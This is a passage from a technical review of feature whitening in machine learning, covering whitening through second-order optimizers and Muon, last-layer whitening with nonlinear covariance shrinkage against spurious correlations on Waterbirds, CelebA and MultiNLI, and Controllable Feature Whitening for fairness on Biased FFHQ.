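Whitening did make training much faster. On large sets of CIFAR-10 images, the fully connected networks reached the same training accuracy in about a hundredth as many passes through the data. Linear classifiers also reached their best test performance sooner on whitened data, but that performance was no better than on the original data. With whitened data, stopping early no longer avoids fitting the noise in directions that originally had little variance, because gradient descent fits that noise as fast as the signal.

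### Whitening through the optimizer

A second-order optimizer can make a model lose the same information even when the data is left unchanged. These optimizers speed up training by using the curvature of the loss. Newton's method, for example, multiplies each gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that describes this curvature. For least squares on centred data, the Hessian is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, gradient descent learns at a rate proportional to s. Newton's method divides that rate by s, so it learns every direction at the same rate.

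Newton's method on the original data therefore gives the same predictions at every step as gradient descent on whitened data, if both start from the same outputs. Wadia and colleagues confirmed this in their experiment with linear classifiers. Very wide networks behave like linear models with one feature per weight, so d is the number of weights, and even a huge dataset can be small by comparison.

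A milder version can avoid the harm. Wadia and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with a regularised form of the Gauss-Newton method, a close relative of Newton's method. The regularised method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of (1 − r)B + rI, where B is the curvature matrix and r lies between 0 and 1. The method is purely second-order when r is 0 and reduces to gradient descent when r is 1.

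In a linear model whose two directions have curvatures 9 and 0.1, gradient descent learns the first 90 times as fast as the second. This ratio falls to about 10 at r = 0.5 and to 1 at r = 0. The method thus evens out the directions with large curvature but leaves those with small curvature slow to learn. Soft-ZCA, the partial whitening described earlier, has a similar effect on a linear model.

The test loss was lowest at about r = 0.5 and lower there than with gradient descent, so some equalizing improved generalization even on ordinary test images. For every r below 1, the network also reached its best validation result in fewer steps. Wadia and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in preference among the leading directions was harmful on this task.

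### The reply from work on shortcuts

In response to the 2021 warning, Holstege and colleagues accept that whitening removes information about the covariance. But they argue that this information favours simple features, so removing it makes a model more robust when those features are spurious.

The two positions are compatible because they rest on different tests. Wadia and colleagues drew their test images from the same distribution as their training images, so their experiments could measure the harm from whitening but not its benefit when a shortcut stops working. Holstege and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which depends on the images where the shortcut fails.

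They also whiten only the final features of a network trained on unwhitened images, which has already used the covariance of the pixels to learn what birds look like. The classifier fitted to those features can still lose information. With 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 2,048 features from a ResNet-50, whitening removes about 27% of the usable numbers by the count above, but worst-group accuracy still rose.

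Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the simple features are the spurious ones. They found no significant gain on MultiNLI, a text dataset where this assumption may not hold, and note that it is sometimes better to encourage a classifier to use directions with large eigenvalues.

### When the core feature is the dominant one

If we swap the sizes of the two features in the earlier max-margin example, the vehicle has a value of +3 or −3 and the background +1 or −1. The smallest weights that separate boats from trucks are then 0.3 for the vehicle and 0.1 for the background, and 90% of the score comes from the vehicle. If we rescale both values to +1 and −1, that share falls to half. The model relied mostly on the vehicle because max-margin training favors large features, and equalizing the features removes that benefit.

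The best evidence for this effect in a neural network comes from research on Muon, an optimizer that has become popular because it trains networks quickly. DeepSeek used it to train its V4 language model. Muon equalizes the directions of each weight update rather than those of the data. Each update is a matrix that can be written as a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, so strengths of 5 and 0.1 both become 1.

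Frans, Abbeel and Levine (2025), in *What Really Matters in Matrix-Whitening Optimizers?*, explain how this relates to whitening. The equalized update equals

(GGᵀ)^(−1/4) G (GᵀG)^(−1/4),

so Muon in effect divides the update by roots of its own second-moment matrices, much as linear whitening divides data by the square root of their covariance matrix. When they trained a language model with 162 million weights, Muon needed only 80% to 83% as many steps as Adam, the standard optimizer, to reach the same validation loss. The advantage may not extend to every optimizer of this family: *Understanding SOAP from the Perspective of Gradient Whitening* (2025) reports that two related ones, SOAP and Shampoo, did not consistently beat Adam.

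Equalized updates can reduce reliance on a dominant shortcut. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (*How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, 2025) trained a network on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. The directions with the most variance corresponded to colour, and those with less variance to the digit's shape. Muon did better than two comparable optimizers on digits with the opposite colour, especially early in training. Vasudeva and colleagues explain this with a linear model in which a simplified Muon, unlike gradient descent, learns all directions at the same rate until each is fully learned.

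#### A pixel that gives away the answer

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested what happens when the shortcut is weak. They added one lit pixel to each MNIST image and chose its position by digit, so every 3 had its pixel in one place and every 4 in another. Both the digit's shape and the pixel's position therefore identified the label. They trained a small convolutional network with either Muon or SGD (stochastic gradient descent), which applies ordinary gradient descent to small random batches of images.

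They tested the networks on two sets of images. The first had ordinary digits without the extra pixel. In the second, each digit had the pixel that belonged to the digit before it, so a 4 had the pixel for a 3. A network's answer to that image showed whether it was relying on the shape ("4") or the pixel ("3").

With the pixel at its standard intensity of 1, SGD relied on the shape alone for much longer than Muon did. By the end of training, the SGD network followed the shape more often than the pixel in images where the two conflicted, while the Muon network followed the pixel more often. SGD's preference remained stable when Dragutinović and colleagues extended training from 10 passes through the data to 100, so it was not a result of stopping too soon.

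They then varied the pixel's intensity. With a faint pixel, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on the digits without pixels, but Muon overtook it as the pixel became brighter. A pixel of intensity a that lights up for one digit in ten has a variance of 0.09a², so doubling the intensity quadruples the variance. SGD learns high-variance directions faster than low-variance ones, so it is slow to learn a faint pixel but quick to learn a bright one, which puts it at a disadvantage on digits without pixels.

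The pattern persisted when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. All the optimizers then did almost perfectly on digits without the pixel, and they differed only on the conflicting images. Adam could also do worse than SGD. This qualifies an earlier result in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), which reports that networks trained with Adam learn richer features than those trained with SGD and are more robust to spurious features.

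The network trained with Muon still encoded the shape. Dragutinović and colleagues fitted linear probes on the last hidden layer and could recover both the shape and the pixel perfectly, whichever optimizer they had used. The optimizers differed in how strongly the output depended on each feature.

The experiment is indirect evidence about whitening, because Dragutinović and colleagues did not whiten the images. They also did not measure the variance of the directions that carried the shape, so they could not predict the intensity at which Muon would overtake SGD. They could test whitening directly by training one network on whitened images and another on the originals, both with SGD, while varying the pixel in the same way.

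#### Losing a shared structure

Besides strengthening spurious features, equalized updates can hurt generalization to unseen combinations of inputs and outputs. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to perform one simple mapping with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, using only 14 of the 49 combinations. With SGD, the network learned one shared solution and also got the other 35 right. With a simplified Muon, it learned the 14 perfectly but did poorly on the rest.

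They found a similar difference in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, which had to continue number sequences with an unfamiliar step size. That result is more fragile, since SGD's advantage disappeared when they added layer normalization, a standard component of transformers, or changed the loss function.

### Small batches and the order of learning

If the preference for large directions helps networks generalize, Muon's strong performance in practice is puzzling. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) propose in *From Parallel to Sequential* that random noise restores much of this preference. Muon learns all directions at the same rate when each update uses the whole training set. In practice, each update uses a small batch of examples, which adds random noise to the gradient.

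In their linear model, Muon without noise responds only to the sign of the remaining error along a direction, so errors of 0.5 and 0.1 both produce an update of 1. With noise, the sign is sometimes wrong, more often when the error is small. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the average updates for these two errors are 0.38 and 0.08, almost the same ratio as the errors themselves. The update is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so the network learns the stronger features first. Jacobs and Burkholz prove this for linear networks with white inputs and show that additional layers strengthen the effect.

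For larger models they measured effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses substantially. In an ImageNet classifier trained with Muon, smaller batches lowered the effective rank, as one would expect if the network had concentrated on fewer, stronger features. In a language model with 162 million weights, the change was consistent but very small. Quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or by 0.3% when they increased the step size to match.

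These experiments contained no known spurious feature, so they don't show how batch size affects reliance on one. If small batches restore the preference for strong features, they should help when the core feature is dominant and hurt when the background is. They also don't restore it completely. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of only 64 images in the pixel experiment, and their Muon network still came to rely more on the pixel than on the digit.

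## Whitening a trained network's features before fitting a classifier

Changing the pixels or the optimizer affects everything a network learns. Holstege and colleagues instead leave the network's training unchanged and replace only its last layer with a linear probe fitted on jointly whitened features.

Whitening a trained network's features can only help if a network that relies on backgrounds still has good features for recognizing birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the birds had their usual background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% on images with a plain grey background. When every bird in the training set had its usual background, these accuracies were 38.4% and 94.6%. A network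 trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%, so the biased networks had learned to recognize birds almost as well.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for a whole picture is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. A new last layer might therefore reduce the background's contribution without losing the bird's.

But a probe can't recover a core feature that the network never learned. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as an easy spurious feature, and a harder core feature in the bottom half. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Probes fitted on balanced data could still recover the core feature when the bottom half showed another digit or a piece of clothing. When the bottom half showed a car or a truck, the probes came close to the best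 possible accuracy only if the halves didn't match in 1% or 5% of the training images.

### The procedure

For Waterbirds, Holstege and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and train it for 50 passes through the biased images.
2. Run the training images through the network and record the 2,048 numbers that its last layer receives for each one.
3. Estimate the covariance matrix of these features and calculate a linear whitening transform from it. Apply the same transform to the validation and test images.
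4. Fit a logistic regression with a ridge penalty, weighting the images so that waterbirds and landbirds count equally.
5. Repeat the fit with 24 penalty strengths, from 0.00001 to 5 million, and keep the one with the best validation accuracy, averaged over the two bird types.

No step uses background labels. Whitening removes the penalty's preference for high-variance features, as the max-margin calculation showed. The third step is the difficult one because the true covariance matrix is unknown.

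### Shrinking the covariance estimate

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images to estimate them from. As a result, the largest eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix tend to be too large and the smallest too small.

For example, suppose every feature truly had variance 1 and no two were correlated. With this many features and images, random matrix theory predicts sample eigenvalues from about 0.12 to 2.73. Plain whitening, which uses the sample eigenvalues unadjusted, would divide the data along the direction with the smallest eigenvalue by √0.12. The training images would then have variance 1 in that direction, but new images would have a variance of about 8. If there were as many features as images, the smallest sample eigenvalue would be close to zero, and whitening could enlarge an unimportant direction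 enormously.

Shrinkage makes the sample eigenvalues less extreme before whitening. Ledoit and Wolf (2022), in *The Power of (Non-)Linear Shrinking*, explain that the ideal replacement for each sample eigenvalue is the true variance of the data along its sample eigenvector. In the example, this variance is 1 in every direction. It generally differs from the true eigenvalue because the sample eigenvectors also point in slightly wrong directions.

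Linear shrinkage moves every eigenvalue towards the average by the same proportion. Soft-ZCA, which adds a constant to every eigenvalue, has the same effect apart from an overall scale. Nonlinear shrinkage moves each eigenvalue by its own amount. Ledoit and Wolf (2020), in *Analytical Nonlinear Shrinkage of Large-Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, derive a formula that replaces a sample eigenvalue s with

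s / {[πrs f(s)]² + [1 − r − πrs H(s)]²}.

Here r is the number of features divided by the number of examples, f(s) is the density of sample eigenvalues around s, and H(s) is the Hilbert transform of f. H(s) is positive when most of the nearby eigenvalues are larger than s and negative when most are smaller, so the formula moves each eigenvalue towards its neighbours. When r is close to zero, the denominator is close to 1, so the eigenvalues hardly change.

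In one illustration, the true eigenvalues are 0.8 and 2, with an average of 1.25. A sample eigenvalue of 1.1 most likely belongs to the group at 0.8, and nonlinear shrinkage lowers it, while linear shrinkage would raise it towards 1.25. In a simulation with 200 variables and 600 observations, nonlinear shrinkage achieved 97% of the possible reduction in estimation loss, compared with 50% for linear shrinkage.

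Holstege and colleagues use the nonlinear formula in all their main results. It is designed to estimate the covariance matrix accurately, not to raise worst-group accuracy, so nothing in it favours the bird over the background.

### A theorem for the whitened classifier

Holstege and colleagues use the artificial data described earlier to analyse what the whitened classifier relies on. In these data, the core feature x is the label g plus noise. The background value is b = k(a + noise), where a is the attribute that usually matches g and k sets the scale. Both noise terms have standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between a and g. The data also contain many noise features unrelated to the label.

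The theorem concerns the max-margin classifier after plain whitening, when the noise features outnumber the training examples and both numbers grow in a fixed ratio. The weights, expressed for the original x and b, approach

w_x = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / [(1 + σ²)² − ρ²]

w_b = ρσ² / (k[(1 + σ²)² − ρ²]).

The background's contribution to the output depends on k·w_b, from which k cancels. The table gives the limits for k = 5.

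| Correlation ρ | Noise σ | w_x | w_b | 5 × w_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.004 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are the cases given earlier. The background b has 25 times the variance of x. Whitening removes this difference in scale, but the classifier still uses b as evidence when x is noisy.

The whitened classifier can still make many errors in the noisy case. Without the noise features, and with σ = 1, it is right about 91% of the time when the attribute matches the label and 64% when it doesn't. A classifier that used only the core would be right 84% of the time in both cases. But when 90% of the examples match, as in training, the whitened classifier is more accurate on average, at 89% against 84%.

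Whitening also depends on exceptions, the examples in which the attribute differs from the label. In the last row of the table, the correlation is 0.99, so one example in 200 is an exception. The background then contributes a third as much as the core, although the core is just as clear as in the first row. As the correlation approaches 1, the contributions become equal, because almost nothing in the data indicates which feature determines the label.

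#### How the proof works

The proof has three steps:

1. A max-margin classifier must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, so its average score must also be at least 1. Among classifiers that meet only this weaker condition, the one with the smallest weights points along the average of the whitened examples, with the sign of each example reversed if its label is −1.
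2. With more features than examples, whitening makes all the training examples equally long and equally dissimilar. The classifier from step 1 therefore gives each of them a score of exactly 1. It meets the stricter condition too, so it is the max-margin classifier.
3. On the original features, this classifier has the smallest weights that reproduce every label exactly. As the dataset grows, its weights on x and b approach those of a least-squares fit of the label on x and b alone.

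The second step relies on the loss of information that Wadia and colleagues warned about. The third also shows that some preference for large features remains in a finite dataset, because the classifier still has the smallest possible weights on the original features. We can use the formulas in the proof to estimate how strong this preference is before the limit. With 1,000 examples, 2,000 noise features and the settings of the table's first row, the core contributes about 0.64 and the background about 0.28 when k = 5, compared with about 0.69 and 0.20 when k = 1. These estimates use the total noise variance of 400 from Holstege and colleagues' simulations.

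#### When features and examples are nearly equal in number

The same formulas show why plain whitening fails when there are almost as many features as examples. In the next table, the number of noise features varies, while the other settings stay fixed at 1,000 examples, k = 5, ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1. The fourth column gives the standard deviation that the noise features add to the output on new data.

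| Noise features | w_x | 5 × w_b | Noise in the output | Accuracy when a and g differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,010 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 83% |
| 1,200 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 99% |
| 2,000 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 93% |

With 1,010 noise features, the classifier relies on the background least but has the lowest accuracy. To reproduce every label exactly, it has to correct the small errors left by x and b. It has barely enough noise features to do this, so it needs very large weights on them, which add random errors to its predictions on new data. With 2,000 noise features, it can spread the corrections over many small weights.

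Holstege and colleagues observed this failure in simulations with 1,000 examples. Plain whitening performed poorly when there were as many noise features as examples. With the shrinkage estimate, worst-group accuracy was nearly perfect when there were fewer noise features than examples, and it remained far above that of ordinary logistic regression when there were more.

They also prove that when the data has fewer features than examples, and x and b contain no noise, the whitened classifier puts a weight of 1 on the core and exactly 0 on everything else. Whitening favours classifiers whose scores on the training examples are all equal, and the core alone gives every example a score of 1. A classifier that used the background would have to correct for the exceptions with noise features, and there are too few noise features to make all the scores equal.

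### Results on three benchmarks

Besides Waterbirds, Holstege and colleagues tested the method on CelebA and MultiNLI. The CelebA task is to recognize blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. The MultiNLI task is to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word in the second sentence, which often accompanies a contradiction. They used BERT, a language model, for this task.

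On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over the same probe without preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over a probe on standardised features. It also significantly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On both image datasets, accuracy averaged equally across groups also rose, so the rare groups' gains outweighed any losses in the others. These results are averages over ten training runs. On MultiNLI, with five runs, the differences were not statistically significant.

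Judging by the two Waterbirds figures, standardising the features lowered worst-group accuracy by about 10 points. If many small features all respond to water, scaling them up without removing their correlations can give the background one strong shared direction. This may explain the drop, but the experiment does not test it.

The shrinkage estimate did better on average than plain whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA, but the differences were not statistically significant. Both datasets have many more training images than features, so plain whitening avoids its worst failure.

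The benefit also seems to extend to newer networks. Holstege and colleagues repeated the image tests with a vision transformer pretrained by DINO, a method that needs no labels, and the text test with DeBERTa-v3, a successor to BERT. The results were similar, except that standardisation now did about as well as whitening on CelebA. Each comparison used only three runs, so small differences could be due to chance.

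### Did the classifier move to smaller directions?

Higher accuracy does not by itself show that whitening worked for the predicted reason. To check, Holstege and colleagues converted each fitted classifier back to the original features and calculated its Rayleigh quotient,

wᵀΣw / wᵀw,

where Σ is the sample covariance matrix of the features and w the classifier's weights. The numerator is the variance of the classifier's output and the denominator is the sum of its squared weights. The quotient is high when the weights point along high-variance directions. In the two-pixel data from the first section, a classifier along the long axis has a quotient of 10.4 and one along the short axis has a quotient of 2.6.

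Without preprocessing, the classifiers pointed largely along the directions with the most variance. After whitening, their quotients were much lower on both MultiNLI and the image datasets. This is good evidence that whitening reduces reliance on high-variance directions in real features, but it doesn't show that those directions contained the spurious feature. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy hardly changed even though the classifier moved to lower-variance directions.

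Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a simple feature in this sense, and that a model may need them to do the task. Another possible reason is that only 7% of the training examples contain a negation word in the second sentence, and a rare feature tends to vary less than one that differs between large parts of the dataset.

A lower quotient is not always better. In the artificial data with 1,000 noise features, a classifier that used only the background would have a quotient of about 25, and one that used only the core would have a quotient of about 1. A classifier that used only noise would have the lowest quotient, about 0.4, but would be useless. Standardisation also lowered the quotient (by less than whitening did), but it reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The quotient can therefore be used to confirm how a classifier changed, but finding out whether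 the change helped requires a test on the rare groups.

### Combining whitening with other methods

Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with three other ways to refit the last layer. These three differ in how they find the examples or features that reveal a shortcut.

**Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)**, by Kirichenko and colleagues, fits a new last layer on held-out images in which every combination of label and background (a "group") is equally common. The background doesn't predict the label in this set, so the classifier is less likely to rely on it. Building the set requires group labels.

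*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduces **Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR)**, which gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network gets wrong. If the network assigns probability p to the correct class, the example's weight is proportional to e^(−cp), where c controls the strength of the effect. With c = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. On Waterbirds, a c of 4.4 gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight. AFR also penalizes the new classifier's weights for moving away from those of the original last layer, which keeps the classifier from fitting only the rare groups. Computing the example weights doesn't require group labels, but Qiu and colleagues do use them to choose the settings.

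**NeuronTune** (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) removes features instead of reweighting examples. It compares how strongly each feature responds to the correctly and incorrectly classified examples of a class. If a feature's median response is higher for the misclassified examples, NeuronTune sets that feature to zero and refits the last layer. This requires no group labels.

The selected features have to be removed completely. On CelebA, Zheng and colleagues measured 87.3% worst-group accuracy when they set these features to zero, but only 71.5% when they multiplied them by 0.2. The refitted layer can probably undo most of this scaling by using larger weights.

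Zheng and colleagues compare the worst-group accuracies of these methods, in percent:

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 |
| DFR | Fitting and choosing settings | 92.4 | 87.0 | 70.8 |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4 | 82.0 | 73.4 |
| NeuronTune | None | 92.5 | 87.3 | 72.5 |

On Waterbirds, all three improve on ordinary training by about 18 to 20 points, more than the 13.5 points that whitening added to a plain probe. The comparison is rough because the two research groups used different baselines and settings.

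#### What whitening adds

Holstege and colleagues changed details of all three methods to isolate the effect of preprocessing. For example, they selected NeuronTune's features once instead of repeatedly. They removed these features before whitening the rest, which matters because each whitened feature can be a mixture of all the original ones.

On Waterbirds, whitening improved the worst-group accuracy of DFR and AFR over both no preprocessing and standardisation. It improved NeuronTune's only over standardisation. On the other datasets it made no significant difference, apart from lowering NeuronTune's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. It also lowered the equally weighted average of the groups' accuracies on CelebA, by 0.8 points for AFR compared with no preprocessing, 0.6 for AFR compared with standardisation, and 0.8 for NeuronTune compared with standardisation.

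The gains may have been so limited because whitening had less left to correct. The Rayleigh quotients show that the three methods had usually moved the classifier away from the largest directions already. DFR on Waterbirds had both the largest gain from whitening and the largest fall in the Rayleigh quotient.

DFR also had very little data on Waterbirds. Only 13 images in this experiment's validation set showed a waterbird on land, so a balanced sample without repeats could contain at most 52 images, each with 2,048 features. Holstege and colleagues averaged the classifiers from ten such samples. With so few images, many classifiers fit perfectly, and the ridge penalty largely determines which one is chosen. Whitening may therefore matter more for DFR on a small dataset than on a large one such as CelebA.

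### The link to spectral decoupling

A penalty on a classifier's outputs can have the same effect as whitening its inputs. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) introduced one such penalty, spectral decoupling, in *Gradient Starvation*, and this is the penalty that Lim and colleagues analysed. With the usual classification loss, an example that the network already classifies confidently contributes little to further training. If the background is enough to classify most images, those images provide only a weak signal for learning about the bird, a problem Pezeshki and colleagues call gradient starvation.

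Spectral decoupling penalizes a network's squared outputs, which discourages it from becoming very confident through a single strong feature. Holstege and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier on centred data, spectral decoupling on the original features is equivalent to logistic regression with a ridge penalty on whitened features, because both penalize the variance of the output.

The equivalence holds only for the form of spectral decoupling that pulls outputs towards zero, not for variants that give each class its own target. It also requires plain whitening, because the shrinkage estimate changes the eigenvalues. The method used in the main experiments therefore only approximates spectral decoupling. In a deep network, the output penalty also affects which features the network learns, while whitening the last layer's inputs can't change those features.

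Holstege and colleagues describe whitening as needing no extra setting for the strength of the output penalty. This is true of the max-margin classifier, which has no penalty to adjust, but in the benchmark tests they had to choose a ridge penalty for the whitened features. They chose it on validation images with the same spurious correlation as the training images, so the selection problem described earlier returns.

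They acknowledge that whitening addresses only one cause of reliance on spurious features, and warn that it may have unintended effects on subgroups that the benchmarks do not record. For instance, measuring how accurately a classifier identifies blond men's hair colour does not show how well it works for people of different ages. They recommend testing the method in each setting where someone plans to use it, and do not determine which set of eigenvalues would make a classifier most robust.

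## Decorrelating features while the network trains

A classifier fitted on whitened features can only use what the network has already learned. Methods that act during training can change the features or train an extra network to find the spurious feature. This also lets them handle shortcuts that have no fixed place in the image. For example, adding noise around the edges of a photograph can hide blue water but not a person's gender, which isn't confined to a particular block of pixels.

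*Controllable Feature Whitening for Hyperparameter-Free Bias Mitigation* (Cho, Cho and colleagues, 2025) deals with shortcuts of both kinds. In one of its datasets, Biased FFHQ, the task is to tell young people from older ones in photographs of faces. In the training set, 99.5% of the women are young and 99.5% of the men are older, so a network can classify nearly all the training photographs correctly by recognizing gender.

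### Controllable Feature Whitening

Let g be the label, here age, and a the attribute that the model should ignore, here gender. The method needs both g and a for every training image. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network to predict g from the biased images, then remove its last layer and freeze the rest. This frozen network, the target encoder, turns each image into a list of numbers, the target features.
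2. Add a second network, the bias encoder, which turns the same image into an equally long list of bias features.
3. Join the two lists, whiten them together, and split the result into a target half and a bias half.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts g from the target half. At the same time, train the bias encoder and another linear classifier to predict a from the bias half.
5. On new images, use the classifier that predicts g.

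Cho and colleagues freeze the target encoder because fairness constraints easily conflict with learning the task. This places their method between refitting the last layer and retraining the whole network.

Whitening makes every number in the target half uncorrelated with every number in the bias half, so no linear function of one half can predict the other. As the bias half becomes better at predicting gender, the target half becomes worse at it, at least for a linear classifier. Many earlier methods pursued the same goal with adversarial learning, which trains an extra classifier to recover the attribute from the features while training the encoder to make that classifier fail. Such training is often unstable, and whitening avoids it by calculating the decorrelated features directly.

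The bias encoder has to be trained through the whitening step. Suppose a target feature t and a bias feature b each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. ZCA whitening turns t into 1.49t − 0.75b, which is uncorrelated with the whitened bias feature but still has a correlation of 0.45 with the original b. Because the bias classifier receives the whitened bias features, training adjusts the bias encoder until those features match the bias attribute.

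All whitening transforms give the same predictions in ridge regression, but the choice matters here because the classifier for g receives only half of the whitened numbers, and an arbitrary rotation would mix the two halves. Cho and colleagues use a method that keeps the whitened target features close to the originals.

### Two kinds of fairness

Fairness researchers define ignoring an attribute in several ways. Demographic parity requires a model to give each answer equally often for both genders. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true label, so the model must classify older women as older as often as it does older men.

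In Biased FFHQ, demographic parity conflicts with accuracy. A model that classified every training image correctly would label 99.5% of the men as older but only 0.5% of the women. It would still satisfy equalized odds, because it would make no errors for either gender.

If age and gender are independent, a model that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. Cho and colleagues treat the two as equivalent in that case, but a model can satisfy demographic parity without satisfying equalized odds. For example, a model that judged every woman's age correctly and every man's wrongly would satisfy demographic parity in a balanced population, because it would call half of each gender older.

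The control setting determines how the method estimates the covariance matrix. Cho and colleagues call it λ, but here κ avoids confusion with the ridge penalty:

Σ_κ = κΣ_equal + (1 − κ)Σ_biased.

Σ_biased weights each combination of age and gender by its share of the training data. Σ_equal gives all four combinations the same weight, which imitates a dataset where age and gender are independent.

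To see what κ does, let g and a both be +1 or −1, with a = g for 99.5% of the images. Their correlation is then 0.99. Suppose that the biased network has learned the target feature t = g + a, and that the bias half has learned a exactly. Apart from a change of scale, whitening subtracts from t the part that a linearly predicts, which leaves

g − 0.99(1 − κ)a.

The table gives the strength of the remaining evidence for the correct age.

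| κ | Common pairing (a = g) | Rare pairing (a = −g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With κ = 0, whitening removes almost all the evidence about age from the common images, because age and gender are nearly perfectly correlated in the training data. Cho and colleagues saw this effect in a real network. At this setting, the training loss settled at a low value for the rare pairings but not for the common ones, which made up nearly all the images. The network's predictions on the training data came close to demographic parity but violated equalized odds, whereas with κ = 1 they came close to equalized odds but violated demographic parity.

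The example suggests that κ = 1 is best, but it leaves out overfitting. Σ_equal gives half its weight to the rare pairings, which make up only one image in 200, and so few faces can't represent the variety of older women and young men. Cho and colleagues found that the gap in test accuracy between common and rare pairings widened as κ increased. They chose κ = 0.25 from the results on Biased FFHQ and kept it for every other dataset, so they call the method free of hyperparameters. The curve they publish for this choice shows test accuracy, so the other datasets are better tests of the setting.

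#### Calculating the transform in training

Whitening each small batch of images requires the inverse square root of a covariance matrix. Cho and colleagues approximate it with five Newton–Schulz iterations, which use only matrix multiplication. For one direction with eigenvalue s, the calculation starts with z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z with z(3 − sz²)/2. The value approaches 1/√s, the factor that gives the direction unit variance.

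Directions with small eigenvalues take more iterations to reach unit variance. If the largest eigenvalue is 1, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 has a variance of only 0.06 after five iterations. The procedure therefore whitens only partially and can leave some correlation between the two halves.

Incomplete whitening may even help. Accuracy on the rare pairings in Biased FFHQ was 76.8% with three iterations, 79.8% with five and 78.7% with seven, compared with 72.7% for ZCA whitening and 71.4% for the Cholesky variant. Cho and colleagues attribute the differences to random variation between batches, which affects some transforms more than others. Full whitening also amplifies noise in the directions with the least variance, which may be another reason.

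### Results with attribute labels

Cho and colleagues measured how much each component contributed on Biased FFHQ. "Loss weighting" reduces how much the common pairings influence the classifier for g.

| Version | Average over the four groups | Rare pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 56.9% |
| Whitening, κ = 0 | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Whitening, κ = 0.25 | 83.9% | 78.1% |
| Whitening, κ = 0.25, and loss weighting | 84.6% | 79.8% |

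These averages imply that accuracy on the common pairings fell from about 99% to 79% at κ = 0, and to about 90% at κ = 0.25. The figures are rough, because the same arithmetic gives an impossible 100.8% for ordinary training with loss weighting. Still, a user whose future photographs resemble the training set would lose considerable accuracy.

The next table covers four datasets. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each object class usually comes with its own kind of image corruption, such as a particular blur. In this version, 0.5% of the training images are exceptions. The last column gives the best competing method in each comparison. SelecMix trains on blends of images that contradict the shortcut, and SSA estimates missing attribute labels.

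| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Controllable Feature Whitening | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, average accuracy | 23.3% | 32.1% | 39.4% (SelecMix) |
| Biased FFHQ, rare pairings | 56.2% | 79.8% | 75.0% (SelecMix) |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 47.2% | 91.0% | 89.8% (SSA) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 74.9% | 93.5% | 92.9% (DFR) |

The weak result on Corrupted CIFAR-10 is probably due to the frozen encoder. When Cho and colleagues used an encoder trained with SelecMix instead, accuracy rose to 42.5%, higher than SelecMix alone. Whitening could remove the corruption from the features but could not add information about the objects that the ordinary encoder had not learned. Similarly, on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, worst-group accuracy was only 63.6%. That was above the 56.7% for DFR, but average accuracy dropped from 88.0% to 69.7%.

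The method also showed limits on another CelebA task, recognizing heavy makeup. Its accuracy on the rare pairings was 60.9%, against 53.7% for the best competitor, but its average accuracy was 65.4%, against 75.9%.

Whitening compares more favourably with adversarial learning. In predicting which celebrities annotators had called attractive, ordinary training violated equalized odds by 27.8 points between men and women. An adversarial method reduced the violation to 24.9 points. Whitening reduced it to 4.2 and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. But across six such tasks, a contrastive method called FSCL+ had a smaller violation than whitening in three, though always with lower accuracy.

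### Flattening the spectrum without labels

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the network receives two altered copies of each photograph, such as two different crops, and learns to give them similar features and to give other photographs different ones. The background can be very useful for matching the copies, because two crops of a boat at sea will usually both contain blue water, while only one may contain the bow.

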